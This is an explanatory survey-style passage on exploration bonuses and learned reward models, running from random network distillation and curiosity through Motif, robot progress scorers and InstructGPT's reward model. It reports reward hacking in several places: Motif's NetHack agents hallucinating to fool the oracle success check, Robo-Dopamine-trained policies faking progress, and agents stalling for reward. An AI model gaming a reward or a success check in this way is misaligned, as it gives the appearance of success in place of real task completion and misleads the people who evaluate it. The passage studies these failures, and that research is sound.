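Burda and colleagues do without a probability model. Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses two neural networks. The target network $f$ gets random weights at the start and never changes, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor network $\hat f$ trains on the screens the agent has visited, to produce the same numbers. The intrinsic reward is the predictor's squared error on the screen that the agent has just reached:

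$$i_t = \lVert \hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on, so the error is high in a new room and falls as the agent revisits it. The researchers tested this on handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and some images of another digit, and its error on unseen images of that digit fell as they added more examples of it.

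In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target on every input, which would remove the bonus from places the agent has never been. This did not happen with the digits, but *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the fading of the bonus during training as a serious drawback of RND, along with RND's dependence on how the target network is initialized.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the game's reward $e_t$ and the intrinsic reward:

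$$G = 2\sum_t 0.999^t\, e_t + \sum_t 0.99^t\, i_t$$

The researchers clip each game reward to between −1 and 1 and divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of how much its returns vary before adding the two. The two rewards have different discount factors because the game's rewards are so far apart. A reward 500 steps away keeps 61 percent of its value with a factor of 0.999, but less than 1 percent with 0.99. Raising the game reward's factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but doing the same for the intrinsic reward hurt it.

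The sum of game rewards stops when the game is over, while the sum of exploration rewards continues into the next game. A player who dies trying to reach a secret room has to start again but can still see the room later, so death should not wipe out the value of future discoveries. If the game rewards also carried over, an agent could collect something easy near the start, die on purpose and repeat. The agent's network therefore estimates the two sums separately and adds the estimates.

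### Scores on six hard games

Burda and colleagues trained the same learning algorithm with the RND bonus, with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, and with no bonus. The table gives average scores at the end of training.

| Game | RND | No bonus | Next-screen prediction error | Best earlier agent | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
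| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,813 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Even agents that never received the game's score found more than half the rooms. RND scored higher than the average human, but the expert tester in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments averaged about four times as many points as RND.

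RND's agents also differed from earlier agents in more than the bonus. They played almost 2 billion frames, while the pseudo-count agent had its 6,600-point run after 100 million. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) kept the learning algorithm fixed and changed only the bonus. Newer bonuses brought no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or the other hard games. On easier games, bonuses sometimes did worse than an agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions. Some of the apparent progress in exploration therefore probably came from better learning algorithms and more experience.

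RND also has trouble with long-term plans. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. The way out is behind two locked doors, so the agent has to save two keys by passing up doors it could open for an immediate reward. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost reward, and agents rarely found the solution.

Later work has continued to improve on these scores. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) uses one prediction loss both to learn a world model and to reward the agent, and reports beating RND on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) trains the predictor to match samples from a normal distribution instead of a fixed output, to make the bonus more consistent.

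### The noisy television

In the table, rewarding errors in predicting the next screen gave a lower score on Montezuma's Revenge than using no bonus. The emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, to stop agents from memorizing a sequence of moves. An agent at the boundary between two rooms therefore could not predict which room it would be in next, so it went back and forth between them, collecting the reward for prediction errors.

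In the noisy-television problem, an agent rewarded for surprise can sit in front of a screen of random static forever, because it will never learn to predict the next image.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to solve it by ignoring whatever the agent cannot influence. Leaves moving in a breeze are hard to predict but make no difference to the agent. The researchers train a network to look at two successive screens and guess which action came between them. Leaves don't help with the guess, so the network's features $\phi$ have no reason to include them. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the reward:

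$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale. The method fails if the agent has the remote control. Changing the channel is one of the agent's own actions, so the features have to register it, and the next channel is still random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, built this case into a maze with a television and an action that changes the channel. The television slowed learning drastically, although with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

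Two years later, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, replaced the prediction error with disagreement. They train five models $f_1, \dots, f_5$ to predict the next state, each from different starting weights and a different random sample of the data. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \lVert f_k(s_t,a_t) - \bar f(s_t,a_t) \rVert^2$$

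where $\bar f$ is the average prediction. In unfamiliar places the models disagree. With enough data about a random event they all learn to predict its average, so the reward disappears even though every prediction is still wrong. The formula doesn't contain the actual next state, so the policy can also improve by following the reward's gradient directly, without reinforcement learning. The team used this version on a real robot arm.

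A coin toss shows how the methods differ. Suppose the agent can press a button that displays heads or tails with equal probability, and has pressed it many thousands of times. The features record heads as 1 and tails as 0.

| Bonus | Value after many presses | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Near 0 | Both screens are familiar |
| Prediction error in learned features | 0.25 before scaling | The best guess, 0.5, is always off by half |
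| Disagreement | Near 0 | All five models predict 0.5 |
| RND | Near 0 | The predictor sees the result and only has to match the target's output for it |

White noise is a harder test because each screen is new. An exact visit count never rises above 1, so its bonus never falls. RND eliminates error caused by randomness in the answer, but its bonus falls only if the predictor learns to match the target on noise in general. Disagreement should handle white noise best in theory, because its bonus falls once its models all predict the average screen. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta found that it also matched or slightly outperformed earlier methods on most ordinary Atari games, where little is random.

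### Learning skills without a task

Another family of intrinsic rewards is based on empowerment, the agent's influence over what happens next. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, use a related idea to learn a set of distinct skills. At the start of each run, their method picks a skill number $z$ at random and gives it to the policy. A discriminator $q$ then tries to work out the number from the states that the agent visits, and the reward is

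$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the chance of picking that skill. With six skills, a state that identifies the skill with certainty earns $\log 6$, or about 1.8, while a state that gives no clue earns 0. On average, this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skill and state, which is the amount that seeing the state reduces uncertainty about the skill. The policy also gets credit for acting as randomly as it can, which pushes the skills further apart. GAIL's policy tries to fool its discriminator, but this one tries to help it.

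Without any task reward, the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. The ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but no skill made it walk in a straight line. The best skill for a task, when trained further on the real reward, improved faster than a new policy, though the comparison didn't count the training needed to learn the skills. With this method, the agent has no incentive to seek out a coin toss, because the result is equally likely under every skill.

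### Motif's preferences over game messages

None of these bonuses use prior knowledge of the world. A novelty bonus rewards finding a key the same way as finding any other new object, even though a person would know that the key may open a door. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) get such knowledge from a language model. They tested this on NetHack, a dungeon game that displays a short message, such as "The door opens.", on 10 to 20 percent of its screens.

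Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, compared pairs of these messages and chose the better one or neither. The researchers collected 500,000 pairs and fitted a reward model $r_\phi$ to the choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then set the lower half of the rewards to zero, to reduce noise, and divided the rest by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the current game:

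$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{r_\phi(\text{message})}{N(\text{message})^3}$$

The second time a message appears, it therefore earns an eighth of the reward it earned the first time. Without this division, agents got stuck in loops, trying to use armour and weapons that their action set did not let them pick up.

Agents trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. Llama 2 was prompted to prefer play that raises the score, such as killing monsters or collecting gold, which makes the result less surprising, but Motif still performed well without this hint. In two tasks that rewarded only reaching the third or fourth dungeon level, agents with RND or with no bonus never succeeded, while Motif made significant progress. RND finished ahead of Motif on the easiest version, which required reaching only the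 second level.

The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. With Motif's reward added to the task's own, agents succeeded about 30 percent of the time. Earlier methods without human demonstrations had made no meaningful progress. But the Motif agents almost never left the first level. They waited for a yellow mould, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. If an agent then left a nearby monster alone for long enough, it might come to look like the oracle, and the program would record a success.

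The 30 percent therefore mostly measures how often agents fooled the success check. The flaw was in the task's own reward, but agents trained on that reward alone never found the trick, because they didn't survive long enough or learn the necessary skills. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", since neither reward led to the exploit on its own. When they changed the check to exclude hallucinating agents, Motif still found the oracle, but less often. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also led agents to go down and look for the real oracle, so the outcome is hard to predict from the prompt.

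### What an exploration reward stands in for

The walker's reward formula is a proxy for walking, whereas an exploration reward is a proxy for how much the agent can learn from a state, which the designer values only because it helps with the task. In this sense, an agent that watches the noisy television is reward hacking, because it collects a high bonus and learns nothing.

Ideally the bonus disappears once the agent has nothing left to learn, leaving it to maximize only the task's reward. Until then, the bonus can change which policy is best, which potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to do. After collecting all the game rewards they could reliably get, RND's agents often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or walking between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stay rare in the agent's experience, so they still look new.

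When novelty is the only reward, it also has to serve as a proxy for success. In the large-scale curiosity study, agents trained without any game reward scored higher than random play in about three quarters of 48 Atari games. Curiosity helps in Breakout, for example, because breaking bricks creates less predictable patterns, and losing the last life brings back the familiar starting wall. The researchers suggest that game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so seeking novelty tends to raise the score. In some games, however, curious agents did worse than random ones.

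Motif's reward is closer to an ordinary proxy for good play, because Llama 2 judges which events are desirable as well as which are informative. It may be a better proxy than the score in some respects. NetHack players start with a pet, and killing it gains points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4 percent of games, compared with 33.4 percent for agents trained on Motif's reward, although the latter figure varied widely between runs.

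## Scoring robots by their progress towards a goal

Many robot tasks have a definite goal, such as an open drawer or a cup in the sink, which allows a more direct reward than Motif's. The reward model has to detect whether the robot has reached the goal, or estimate how far away it is.

### Yes or no, distance, and steps to go

The simplest goal reward is

$$r(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ meets the goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

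This is hard to misinterpret but gives no guidance before the first success. A second design measures distance. A network $\phi$ turns each camera image into a vector, and the reward is higher the closer that vector is to the vector of a goal image $g$:

$$r(s) = -\lVert \phi(s) - \phi(g) \rVert$$

Comparing raw pixels would not work well, since a moving shadow can change more pixels than a closing gripper. The third design is Hartikainen and colleagues' estimate of the steps still needed, $\hat d(s,g)$:

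$$r(s) = -\hat d(s, g)$$

A robot may need more steps to reach its goal from a nearby position than from one farther away. Suppose a gripper has to reach a cup and moves 2 centimetres per step. At position A, it is 4 centimetres from the cup, but a glass pane blocks the direct path, and the pane's nearest edge is 20 centimetres away. The gripper has to travel 20 centimetres to the edge, 4 across and 20 back, which takes 22 steps. Position B is 12 centimetres from the cup with nothing in the way, so the gripper can reach it in 6 steps.

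| Reward | A, behind the glass | B, on the open side |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0 | 0 |
| Minus the distance in centimetres | −4 | −12 |
| Minus the number of steps | −22 | −6 |

The distance reward ranks A above B, and an agent at A would have to go through ten steps of falling reward to get around the edge. A learned space avoids this only if training has placed A far from the goal. VIP, a method from 2022, is designed to learn a space in which distance reflects how reachable the goal is.

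If a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the goal, the ideal shaping potential would be minus the exact number of steps remaining. In practice, the estimate of that number comes from recordings of robots or people, so it also reflects how slowly they moved.

Rewarding an agent for its current progress at every step can also make stalling score higher than finishing. Suppose a model scores progress from 0 to 1, the agent receives that score as its reward at every step, and the run ends on success or after 100 steps. An agent that gains 0.1 per step finishes in ten steps and collects 5.5 points. One that advances at the same rate but stops at 0.9 and waits collects about 86. If the reward is instead the change in progress at each step, the first agent gets 1 point and the second gets 0.9.

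### Using models trained on images and text

All three designs need some way to specify the goal. With a model such as CLIP, which learned from images and their captions to give matching pairs similar vectors, a sentence is enough. The reward is the cosine similarity between the camera image $o$ and the instruction $\ell$:

$$r(o, \ell) = \frac{\phi_I(o) \cdot \phi_T(\ell)}{\lVert \phi_I(o) \rVert\,\lVert \phi_T(\ell) \rVert}$$

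Here $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are the image and text networks, and both stay frozen while the agent trains. MineCLIP (2022) applies the idea to short clips of Minecraft, using a model trained on narrated gameplay videos. RoboCLIP scores a video of the whole run and gives the reward at the end. Rocamonde and colleagues (2023) used CLIP with single images and a one-sentence description to train a simulated humanoid to kneel.

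Much of the similarity is unrelated to the task. An image of a standing humanoid might score 0.26 for "a humanoid robot kneeling" and an image of a kneeling one 0.29, because both show a humanoid robot. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore let users add a second sentence that describes the neutral situation, and reduce the parts of the image vector that do not lie along the line from the neutral sentence to the goal sentence. In their July 2026 survey of progress models, Zhang and colleagues describe frozen scores of this kind as a semantic prior rather than a calibrated measure of progress, and note that users often have to normalize, threshold or difference them.

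*RL-VLM-F* (2024) uses comparisons instead of scores. Models can usually compare two alternatives more reliably than they can score each one. A vision-language model such as GPT-4 Vision or Gemini receives two images from the agent's experience and a sentence describing the goal. It first describes how well each image achieves the goal, then turns that description into a preference in response to a second prompt. The reward model is trained on these preferences alongside the policy, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues. The drawback is that each new task needs its own reward model.

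### How RoboReward constructs failures

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained one vision-language model to score many different robots' attempts at many tasks. The model receives a written instruction and a video of a complete attempt, and returns a whole-number score from 1 to 5.

| Score | State at the end of the video |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
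| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

The main difficulty was that Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories, consists almost entirely of successes. A model trained only on successes could learn to answer 5 every time, so the team took up to 1,200 episodes from each dataset in the collection and added RoboArena, a set of real policy evaluations in which people had scored both successes and failures.

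To get more examples of failure, Lee and colleagues paired successful videos with new instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot shows success at that command, partial progress towards putting the pepper on a shelf, and failure at cleaning the pot. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describes each video and plans a different way for it to fall short for each score from 1 to 4. A smaller model then writes the four commands, and GPT-5 mini checks them and rejects inconsistent sets. The team also cut successful videos short, so that they end with the original instruction only partly completed.

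This produced 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing, and no task description appeared in more than one set. The team used the training examples to fine-tune the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba.

The constructed failures are limited because the robot moves competently in all of them. It either completes a different task, in the relabelled videos, or stops early, in the cut ones. Neither kind of video shows errors such as a gripper slipping off a handle, which a half-trained policy is likely to produce. Only RoboArena supplies failures of that kind, and all of its episodes come from one robot platform.

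### The benchmark of 22 models

The 2,831 test examples form RoboRewardBench. One person checked each example and discarded it if the score did not fit the video. The benchmark reports the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and correct scores. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

| Model | Overall | RoboArena | Open X-Embodiment |
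|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.683 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 0.801 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.894 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 | 1.614 |

RoboReward 8B ranked first, although the commercial models all date from 2025 and have since had successors. No model did well on everything. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of any model on one dataset from Berkeley, 0.395, but 1.394 on another dataset. RoboReward 8B also had an error of 1.394 on a task where two arms unfold a towel.

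The high rank of GPT-5 mini deserves some suspicion. It helped construct and filter the failures from Open X-Embodiment, and the people who checked the test examples could see its explanation of each score. On RoboArena, where the scores came from human evaluators, it did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B. This has little effect on the overall figure, which weights 23 datasets equally. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 test examples but counts for only about 4 percent of the result.

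In one ablation (an experiment that removes part of the method), Lee and colleagues trained the 4B RoboReward model without any constructed failures. Its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its RoboArena error fell slightly, from 0.806 to 0.797. They conclude that the constructed failures help the model generalize across robots and scenes. They may be right, but the only failures in the other 22 datasets were constructed in the same way as those in the training data, so the result is equally consistent with the model having learned to recognise constructed failures.

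### Whether accuracy produced better policies

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a lower error leads to a better policy. They first worked in Robomimic, a simulator in which the correct score is known, and fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict one of three rewards: success or failure, continuous progress, or progress in five levels. Policies trained on either kind of predicted progress did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true success signal, while those trained on predicted success did much worse.

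The true signal was also a yes-or-no reward, so the problem was errors in predicting the reward rather than its being binary. These errors probably matter more with a binary reward because one mistake turns a failure into a full success, while a mistake of one level out of five changes the reward much less.

The team then took reward models from different stages of training, measured their errors on unseen episodes, and used each one to train policies on three tasks. Reward model accuracy correlated with final policy performance at 0.83. This is encouraging, but the checkpoints came from the same kind of model and learned from the same simulated tasks, so the correlation might be weaker across models that make different kinds of mistakes.

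The final test used a real WidowX arm and two tasks the reward models had not seen. The policy first learned from demonstrations, then trained for 6,000 steps on rewards from either a person, RoboReward 8B, or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about robots. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
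|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The order matches the benchmark's, but two reward models are too few to establish a trend. On the drawer task, the person and RoboReward differ by only two successes in 20 trials.

The kind of error probably mattered as much as its average size. In one attempt, the gripper collapsed beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER gave it 5 out of 5. In another, the drawer opened and the score was 2. Mean absolute error counts overscoring and underscoring equally and ignores whether the errors are consistent. If a scorer rated every attempt one level too low, except those already at the lowest level, it would have a large error but still rank the attempts almost correctly. A small average error is compatible with giving full marks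 to one particular failure, which a policy could then learn to produce.

### What progress models take in and return

RoboReward judges an attempt after it ends. A policy learns faster if the reward also indicates which part of the attempt went well, so other models score progress during the attempt. Zhang and colleagues sort these models by how they represent the current situation, how they specify the goal, and what they output.

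A model that uses only the current image is fast, but different stages of a task can look identical. For example, a robot packing two boxes picks up the first and the second in much the same way. Using a history of images helps tell such stages apart but is slower. Other models compare two moments, such as before and after an action. The goal can be given as a sentence, an image, a demonstration or a program. Sentences are the easiest to supply but often leave out physical details.

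The output can be a score for the current state, a change in progress, a ranking of alternatives or reward code like Eureka's. Changes in progress suit reinforcement learning well, but small errors add up. If a model overestimates each of 50 changes by 0.01 on a scale where 1 is the complete task, the total is too high by half the task.

| Model | Input | Output | Learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
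| RoboReward | Instruction and complete video | Score from 1 to 5 | Successes, constructed failures and human scores |
| Robometer | Instruction and video | Progress, success and preference between videos | Progress labels and comparisons of attempts |
| TOPReward | Instruction and video so far | Log-probability of completion | No reward training |
| Robo-Dopamine | Images of the start, the goal, and before and after a step | Change in progress | Step-by-step progress labels |

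### Robometer and comparisons between attempts

The frames of a successful demonstration are easy to label with progress, but once a robot has knocked a cup off the table, it is hard to decide what percentage of the task is complete. People can often still tell which of two attempts went better, so *Robometer* (2026) trains one model on comparisons between whole attempts as well as on frame-by-frame progress and success. Failed attempts can then contribute without a progress label for every frame.

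Two other teams have tested the 4-billion-parameter version, and both found that it scored a random success above a random failure 93 percent of the time. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) used 279 attempts by a low-cost arm, and *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 400 attempts at four tasks. In the *Dream2Reward* set, all 166 failures came from a trained policy and 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, so a scorer could do well partly by recognising how people move the robot.

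### TOPReward reads a probability

TOPReward needs no reward training at all. Chen and colleagues give a frozen vision-language model the video so far, with a statement that it shows a robot completing the instruction, and ask whether the statement is true. Instead of letting the model write an answer, they read off the probability it assigns to the word "True" as the next token:

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{frames } 1 \text{ to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

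An earlier training-free method, GVL, shuffles a video's frames and prompts the model to write a progress percentage for each. This works with some commercial models but poorly with open ones. Chen and colleagues suspected that the open models understood the videos but were bad at producing numbers. The table supports this explanation, since both GVL and TOPReward use the same model, Qwen3-VL 8B. The first two columns give the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames in successful videos, and the last gives the chance that a successful video scores higher than a failed one.

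| Method | Open X-Embodiment | ManiRewardBench | Success above failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0.218 | 0.316 | 0.728 |
| TOPReward | 0.874 | 0.942 | 0.939 |
| Robometer 4B | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.930 |

ManiRewardBench is the TOPReward team's own benchmark, and the last column uses a score that combines several prompts. The method is also sensitive to the prompt's format and to which words' probability it measures. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interface requires a chat format, TOPReward's correlation on Open X-Embodiment was only 0.430, below GVL's 0.572. Chen and colleagues also tried measuring the probability of the words in the instruction, which worked less well. They suspect that an apple in the picture makes the word "apple" likely whether or not the robot has peeled it.

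The probabilities are meaningful mainly in comparison with each other. For 150 successful videos, the average log-probability was −1.68 with the correct instruction, or about 19 percent, and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks, or 0.6 percent. Taken literally, 19 percent would wrongly suggest that most of the successful attempts had failed.

Chen and colleagues used the score for imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. They trained a policy to imitate demonstrations, giving more weight to steps that raised the score than to steps that lowered it. This beat ordinary imitation on all six real tasks they tried, with 10 trials each. For example, successes at placing a doll in a box rose from 7 to 10.

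### Robo-Dopamine and reward hacking

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 35 million samples from real robots, simulations and videos of people to predict how far one step advances a task. They adapt the model to each new task and use its predictions for policy-invariant reward shaping, so in principle a bad prediction can slow learning but not change the best policy. They report higher reward accuracy than earlier models, and higher success rates in simulation and on real robots.

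In an outside test, *Dream2Reward* used Robo-Dopamine's reward to train policies from scratch on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. The policies solved neither. On the microwave task, the 20 percent of checkpoints that Robo-Dopamine scored highest had a true success rate of 0.5 percent. The policies had learned to look as if they were making progress without closing the door.

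A team with a competing method ran the test, using one camera and a frozen model. Robo-Dopamine can combine several views and normally adapts to the task, so the result shows that the raw score can be exploited, but not how well the complete method works.

### Later frames and further progress

Progress labels are expensive, so many teams use time instead, assuming that later frames of a successful demonstration are further along. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) take eleven evenly spaced frames from each video and label them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

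Elapsed time is a roughly accurate measure of progress on average, but it is wrong in many cases. A robot may spend half its time aligning a plug and then insert it in a second. It may wait, search, or drop an object and pick it up again. A model trained on elapsed time learns to score all of this as steady progress.

The usual test has the same weakness, because the rank correlation in the TOPReward table compares scores with the order of the frames. A program that ignored the video and returned the frame number would get a perfect 1. Chen and colleagues recognised this and added a test in which the model has to match each of 20 videos to its own instruction among 20 candidates. After normalization, TOPReward put 42 percent of the weight on the correct pairs and Robometer put 15 percent, while chance would give 5 percent. Robometer's scores therefore depend much less on the instruction than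 its correlation of 0.838 might suggest.

A progress model's accuracy at predicting exact time labels may be a poor measure of how useful its scores are for training a policy. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning reduced their model's average error from 0.378 to 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1, but always answering 0.5 would give an error of about 0.27 if the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven labels. Policies trained further in simulation on the fine-tuned model's scores still improved, and by more than with the same team's yes-or-no or comparison rewards.

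Failures create a more serious problem, because a failed attempt can end in a state that looks nearly finished. If a robot carries a cup to the shelf and drops it at the last moment, the arm is where it should be and most of the image matches a success. Dream2Reward therefore scores movements instead of states. From successful demonstrations, it learns to predict how the image's vector should change over the next half second. With $v$ for the predicted change and $u$ for the actual one, the core of the reward is

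$$r = \cos(u, v)\,\exp\!\left(-\left|\log \frac{\lVert u \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\right|\right)$$

A movement in the right direction scores 0.5 if it is half or twice as large as predicted. A movement in the opposite direction scores below zero. With this reward, the policies nearly always succeeded on both the drawer and the microwave.

### A benchmark with mistakes and recoveries

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests progress models on attempts that go wrong and then recover. It contains 3,156 episodes, about 15.7 hours, of a robot turning parcels and scanning medicine bottles. Labels mark the stages of each task and every frame in which the robot is making a mistake, such as closing the gripper on nothing. All the episodes end in success, and 263 of them include mistakes.

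The target for the models rises steadily within each stage and falls during a mistake. If progress had been rising by $\alpha$ per frame and stood at $v$ when a mistake of $L$ frames began, it falls by

$$\beta = \min\!\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right)$$

per frame, and afterwards rises again towards the end of the stage. For example, if progress was rising by 0.002 per frame and had reached 0.4, a mistake lasting 50 frames lowers it to 0.3. The size of the setback thus depends on how long the mistake lasts and not on how much work it undoes. Dropping a bottle takes little time, so it costs little, even if the robot has to start the stage again. Wang and colleagues describe the targets as a proxy, and they have released the underlying labels so that others can define different ones.

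They compared their own model, REMORA, with SARM, an earlier model that also uses stage labels. Both trained on the same targets.

| Task and model | Average error | Rank correlation with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels, REMORA | 0.011 | 0.999 |
| Parcels, SARM | 0.018 | 0.988 |
| Bottles, REMORA | 0.033 | 0.959 |
| Bottles, SARM | 0.035 | 0.978 |

On the bottle task, where mistakes are common, REMORA has a slightly lower error, but SARM orders the frames better. REMORA's clearest advantage is that its estimates fluctuate much less from frame to frame.

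REMORA predicts a probability for each level of progress, because the same image can fit two stages. It then picks the peak closest to its previous estimate instead of the median, which can jump between stages. If REMORA gives 55 percent to a level near 0.2 and 45 percent to one near 0.7, the median is near 0.2, but a small shift in the probabilities moves it to 0.7. Using the median raised the average error on the bottle task from 0.033 to 0.060. On the parcel task, where only one of the 196 test episodes contains a mistake, the median did slightly better.

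The scores are a weaker test of how models handle mistakes than the benchmark's purpose suggests. Only 25 of the 120 bottle episodes in the test contain a mistake, and mistakes fill about 3 percent of the bottle task's labelled frames. Wang and colleagues do not report the error on those frames separately, so a model could miss many mistakes and still have a good average. They also have not yet trained a policy on REMORA's estimates, which would show whether the model remains reliable when a policy learns to exploit its errors.

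## The reward model behind InstructGPT

An image can show that a robot has reached its goal of opening a drawer, because an open drawer looks much the same however the robot opened it. A good summary or a helpful answer has no such recognizable end state, so researchers at OpenAI returned to human comparisons, the method of Christiano and colleagues.

### The move from video clips to text

The policy is now a language model, which receives a prompt $x$, such as a question or an article, and generates a response $y$. The reward model takes both as input.

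Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four responses to each prompt, since reading the prompt takes the same time however many responses follow it. The reward model was trained on these picks with the first step of the Plackett–Luce formula, which models the choice of one winner from the whole set. 5,000 picks were enough to train GPT-2 to continue stories cheerfully. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88 percent of cases, and in 77 percent to those of a model trained on a sentiment classifier for product reviews.

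The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 human choices, the model had mostly learned to copy, reproducing whole sentences 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones in 96 percent of cases, but they preferred a simple program that always copies the first three sentences to the model by 55 percent to 45. Labellers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had not been evaluating the quality the researchers intended.

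Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put much more work into the labels. They sent out comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, wrote detailed instructions and gave labellers regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 percent). Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting reward to human-written summaries of Reddit posts 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the human-written summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

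### Who ranked the responses

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to almost any request a customer might make. They trained InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three stages.

1. Labellers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.
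2. Labellers ranked several model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. The SFT model trained on the reward model's scores for its responses to another 31,000 prompts, which needed no labels.

Most of the prompts in the second stage, and all of those in the third, came from customers trying earlier versions of the model.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to do the labelling. They first took a screening test, which measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers on rankings and on which texts were sensitive. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, three quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American at 17 percent. The labellers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. Members of a second group,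 who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time.

Most of the comparisons were each labelled by only one person, to save money. With a single label, a pair that would split the labellers evenly looks the same in the data as one on which they would all agree.

While producing training data, the labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared more about these. The reward model was therefore trained to a different standard from the one used to judge the finished system.

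### How a ranking trains the reward model

The reward model is a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues replaced its last layer, which normally scores every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number for the whole response. They used the same reward model to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, so the largest policy was about 29 times the size of the reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted labelers' choices better, but its training was less stable and would have required far more computing power.

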